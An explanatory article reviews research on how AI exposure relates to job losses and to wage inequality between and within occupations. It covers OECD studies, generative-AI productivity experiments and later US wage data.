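Fewer workers report losing a job to AI than fear losing one. Fortune's *ChatGPT said you'd lose your jobs right now* (2026) covered a US poll of 1,250 employed adults, in which about 3% said they had lost a job to AI since 2023 and 6% said they had moved into a role AI created. The poll excluded people who had lost a job and were still looking for another. In the OECD survey, 8% of workers knew of AI-related job cuts at their employer, and 16% seriously feared losing their own job to AI within a year.

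Among the firms in that survey that linked staff cuts to AI, 47% said beginners had suffered more than experienced staff. Of these firms, 38% had paused hiring, 28% had laid people off, and another 31% had done both. Existing staff may not notice a hiring pause, so the 8% could understate how many employers have cut back because of AI.

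## Did AI widen the gaps in pay?

After two studies of technology and jobs, Georgieff examined pay in *Artificial intelligence and wage inequality* (2024), which covers 19 OECD countries from 2014 to 2018. He found no sign that AI had changed the gap between high-wage and low-wage occupations. Within occupations, however, pay inequality fell more, or rose less, where exposure to AI was higher.

Pay gaps between occupations and within them can change independently. If every lawyer gets a 10% pay rise and cleaners get none, the gap between the two occupations widens, but relative pay among lawyers stays the same.

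Hyee writes in her later review that Georgieff matched the exposure score from their 2021 study to wage data from the European Union's Structure of Earnings Survey and the US Current Population Survey.

### Pay between occupations

Low-paid occupations were catching up during this period. *What impact has AI had on wage inequality?*, the OECD's policy brief on the study, reports that average real wages rose by 11.6% for assemblers and 9.5% for personal service workers, but by only 5% for business professionals and 2.7% for chief executives. The OECD attributes this largely to minimum wage increases, which protected low-paid workers against inflation.

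Georgieff found no association between an occupation's exposure to AI and its wage growth. So these figures don't show that AI held down pay at the top, even though business professionals and chief executives are also among the workers most exposed to it.

Earlier US research was mixed. Hyee cites a study by Felten, Raj and Seamans, who created the original exposure score. They found that wages grew faster in more exposed occupations, mainly those that were well paid or needed software skills. Acemoglu and colleagues found no such link. An OECD report on Korea, *The impact of AI on the labour market*, describes AI's wage benefits as concentrated among high-income and highly skilled workers, which is closer to Felten and colleagues' finding than to Georgieff's.

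### Pay within occupations

Georgieff measured wage inequality within each occupation by the p90/p10 ratio, which is the hourly wage that only the top tenth of workers exceed divided by the wage that only the bottom tenth fall below. Between 2014 and 2018, this ratio grew 1.5 percentage points less in occupations with one standard deviation more exposure to AI, about the difference in exposure between managers and sales workers.

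A hypothetical example shows how small this is. Suppose the 90th-percentile wage in an occupation is €25 an hour and the 10th-percentile wage is €10, a ratio of 2.5. If the lower wage stays at €10 and the ratio grows by 3.5%, the higher wage rises to about €25.88. If the ratio grows by 2% instead, the higher wage rises to €25.50, which is 38 cents an hour less.

The ratio fell in most occupations, so lower growth in the ratio usually meant a larger fall. Inequality declined most in highly exposed occupations, such as managers, business professionals, and science and engineering professionals.

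The link remained statistically significant when Georgieff controlled for other factors. Minimum wages are an unlikely explanation. They mainly raise the lowest wages in low-paid occupations, where exposure to AI is usually low, so they would have narrowed pay gaps most in the least exposed occupations. Georgieff found the opposite. Something else that held back the highest professional salaries in those years could still explain the result.

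### Did weaker performers catch up or leave?

Georgieff suggests two explanations. One is that AI helps weaker performers most. An AI system learns from examples of good work, so it passes on the methods of the best workers, who have little to gain from them. The other is that weaker performers leave because they cannot switch to tasks that AI does not do, so the workers who remain are more alike. Hyee gives the example of stock analysts, some of whom may have left the profession because they could not adapt to AI forecasting tools.

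Selection can lower the p90/p10 ratio without anyone getting a pay rise, because the ratio can fall when low-paid workers leave an occupation. In an occupation with 100 workers, where 20 earn €10 an hour, 60 earn €15 and 20 earn €25, the ratio is 2.5. If 15 of the workers on €10 leave, the p10 rises to €15 and the ratio falls to about 1.7. Pay looks more equal only because the figures no longer include those 15 workers, who may be unemployed or in worse jobs.

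Researchers would need to follow individual workers to tell the explanations apart, because both predict a narrower spread of wages in 2018 than in 2014. If AI helps weaker performers, the same low-paid people should gain on their colleagues over time. If the cause is selection, those who stay should see little change, while low-paid workers should become more likely to leave exposed occupations.

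The indirect evidence is mixed. Lane (2024), in *Who will be the workers most affected by AI?*, extended Georgieff and Hyee's employment analysis to 2022 and found that employment growth was 11.3 percentage points higher with each additional standard deviation of AI exposure. Exposed occupations were therefore not losing workers overall, although employers could have replaced weaker workers with stronger ones.

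Georgieff found no sign that the pay gap between young and prime-age workers had narrowed in occupations exposed to AI, although it should have if AI mainly helped inexperienced workers. He also found no effect on the gap between men and women. Unequal access may partly explain the second result, since Lane reports that men with university degrees are overrepresented among the workers who use AI.

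### Experiments with generative AI

Evidence that AI helps weaker performers comes mainly from experiments with generative AI. *The Impact of Artificial Intelligence on Productivity, Distribution and Growth* (2024), an OECD paper, reviews several of them. In a study of customer support by Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, an AI assistant raised the productivity of novice and low-skilled agents by 34% but made little difference to experienced ones. Noy and Zhang gave half of the participants in a writing experiment access to ChatGPT, which reduced inequality in their performance. Peng and colleagues found that less experienced software developers gained more from a coding assistant.

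Chen and Meng (2026), in *When AI Levels the Playing Field*, explain this pattern with a simple equation for a worker's output on a task:

y = hφ + αA

Here h is the worker's skill and φ is how much the task depends on skill. The term αA is AI's contribution, which is the same for everyone, as when a chatbot writes a first draft that each person then edits. Suppose an expert produces 10 units without AI and a novice produces 5. If AI adds 5 units for each, they produce 15 and 10. The expert is still 5 units ahead but now produces 1.5 times as much as the novice instead of twice as much.

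The equation does not fit every task. Chen and Meng cite an experiment by Dell'Acqua and colleagues in which less able consultants did worse on tasks that AI handles badly because they relied on it too much. More able consultants could still benefit from using AI on these tasks.

An online experiment by Haslberger, Gingrich and Bhatia produced the results closest to Georgieff's two findings. In a representative sample of working-age people in the UK, ChatGPT reduced differences in performance within occupations, but not between occupations or levels of education.

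All of these experiments measured performance, and pay may not change in the same way. In *AI Narrows Performance Gaps*, Lichtinger argues that AI might benefit senior and more skilled workers more, even if it narrows the gap between people doing a fixed task. He and Hosseini found that junior employment fell sharply at firms that adopted generative AI, compared with firms that did not, while senior employment hardly changed. Some novices who would have benefited from the tool may therefore not be hired.

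Chen and Meng describe another way pay could become less equal. As AI makes workers' skills more alike, more of the profit may go to firms with valuable data, computing power and distribution networks. If those firms share some of it with their staff, wages rise there and fall behind elsewhere. Pay could then become more equal within firms but less equal between them.

In their model, whether AI increases overall inequality depends on how much of their profits firms pass on to workers. Inequality rises if a 10% increase in a firm's profit raises its wages by more than about 1.7%, and falls if wages rise by less. This threshold lies within the plausible range from earlier research, so the model cannot predict which will happen. The model also assumes that a few firms control the best AI. If cheap, open systems spread widely instead, inequality falls in the model however firms share their profits.

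### Later evidence on wages

In *Robots & AI exposure and wage inequality*, Jaccoud (2025) used the same European earnings survey for 19 countries and reached the opposite conclusion from Georgieff. Within occupations, pay was more unequal where exposure to AI was higher, especially among the best paid. Jaccoud argues that AI makes highly skilled people more productive, which would increase their lead over colleagues. Georgieff was among the researchers who shared exposure data for the study.

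One possible reason for the disagreement is that professional occupations, which are highly exposed, may have had a wide spread of pay long before AI. Georgieff avoided this problem by looking at how the spread changed.

In Chen and Meng's US data on 635 occupations, the p90/p10 ratio in 2023 was higher in more exposed occupations. But between 2019 and 2023 it fell by about 10% on average, and by slightly less in the more exposed ones. This difference was no longer statistically significant when they compared occupations within the same broad group. They used the same ratio as Georgieff for a later period and found neither the narrowing he reported nor a clear widening. They do not treat this as a test of their model, because the period includes only the first months of widespread generative AI and because exposure does not measure use.

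Evidence on pay gaps between occupations has changed more. *Abundant Intelligence and Deficient Demand* (2026) compares 22 broad groups of US occupations. Between 2019 and 2023, wages grew more slowly in the groups more exposed to AI, while employment showed no clear link to exposure. With so few groups, anything else that raised pay in low-wage work during the pandemic and recovery could have produced the same pattern.

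In *AI exposure by U.S. occupations and work tasks*, Chanoi and Bangert Drowns (2025) measured exposure to AI by what people asked the AI model Claude to do. They found a small positive correlation between exposure and income. Pay tended to be higher in jobs where people used AI to work more efficiently and lower in jobs where it replaced their work. These correlations do not show that AI changed pay.

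*The Wage Effects of Generative AI* (Azar, Giné and Sanz-Espín, 2026) provides better evidence of a change because it tracks US wages before and after ChatGPT's release in November 2022. It compares occupations at the 90th and 10th percentiles of exposure in industries that rely on office and knowledge work, such as finance and professional services. By 2025, median hourly wages in the more exposed occupations had fallen by 4.9% relative to the less exposed ones, with no detectable change in employment.

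The relative fall was larger for new positions, at 10.8% by 2026. These starting wages are partly estimated from job adverts, salary websites and other sources, but the wages in the adverts alone also fell, by 8.7%. The results held after allowing for remote work and for economic shocks to particular industries or firms.

Wages fell most in junior positions, by about 7.5%, compared with 3.2% in mid-level ones, and showed no statistically significant change in senior ones. They fell for junior workers in every age group, including those over 40. Workers in exposed occupations also became less likely to move directly to another job, which suggests they had fewer good offers elsewhere and less bargaining power. They did not become more likely to drop out of work for long periods, so the selection effect is not an obvious explanation for these results.

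The findings of Azar and colleagues suggest that generative AI may be starting to reverse the long trend of new technology favouring skilled workers, which would narrow the pay gap between occupations. A model by Rockall, Tavares and Pizzinelli (2025), in *AI Adoption and Inequality*, also indicates that AI could reduce wage inequality, unlike earlier automation. But the findings of Azar and colleagues also imply that pay within exposed occupations is likely to become less equal if junior staff lose more than their senior colleagues. Novices may be seeing the largest productivity gains without a rise in pay.

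### What a result from 2014–2018 can show

Georgieff's result suggests that early AI did not widen pay gaps in the occupations where it seemed most likely to have an effect. It provides little evidence about current systems because his data end four years before ChatGPT. The summary of his paper in Job Market Monitor's *Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024) also warns against extrapolating from a period when few firms used AI.

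The same gap in time weakens the support he draws from the experiments. They tested tools that workers did not have between 2014 and 2018, so they show that AI can help weaker performers, but not that it did so in those years. Low adoption also makes it harder to credit AI with the narrowing. If only a few people in an occupation used it, their pay would have had to change a lot to shift the ratio for the whole occupation. The OECD brief acknowledges that it is hard to say whether the relationship is causal.

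The brief nevertheless draws on the study to recommend that governments keep monitoring AI's effects on wages, productivity and skills, and that training policies consider targeting lower-skilled workers who are able to use AI. It also argues that firms will struggle to attract top performers unless they pay them for the data used to train AI systems.

The advice on training depends on AI helping weaker performers. If they were leaving their occupations instead, those who could not use AI would need the most support, and they might need help finding other work. Paying top performers for their data would raise wages at the top of an occupation, which could undo some of the narrowing in pay gaps that Georgieff found.
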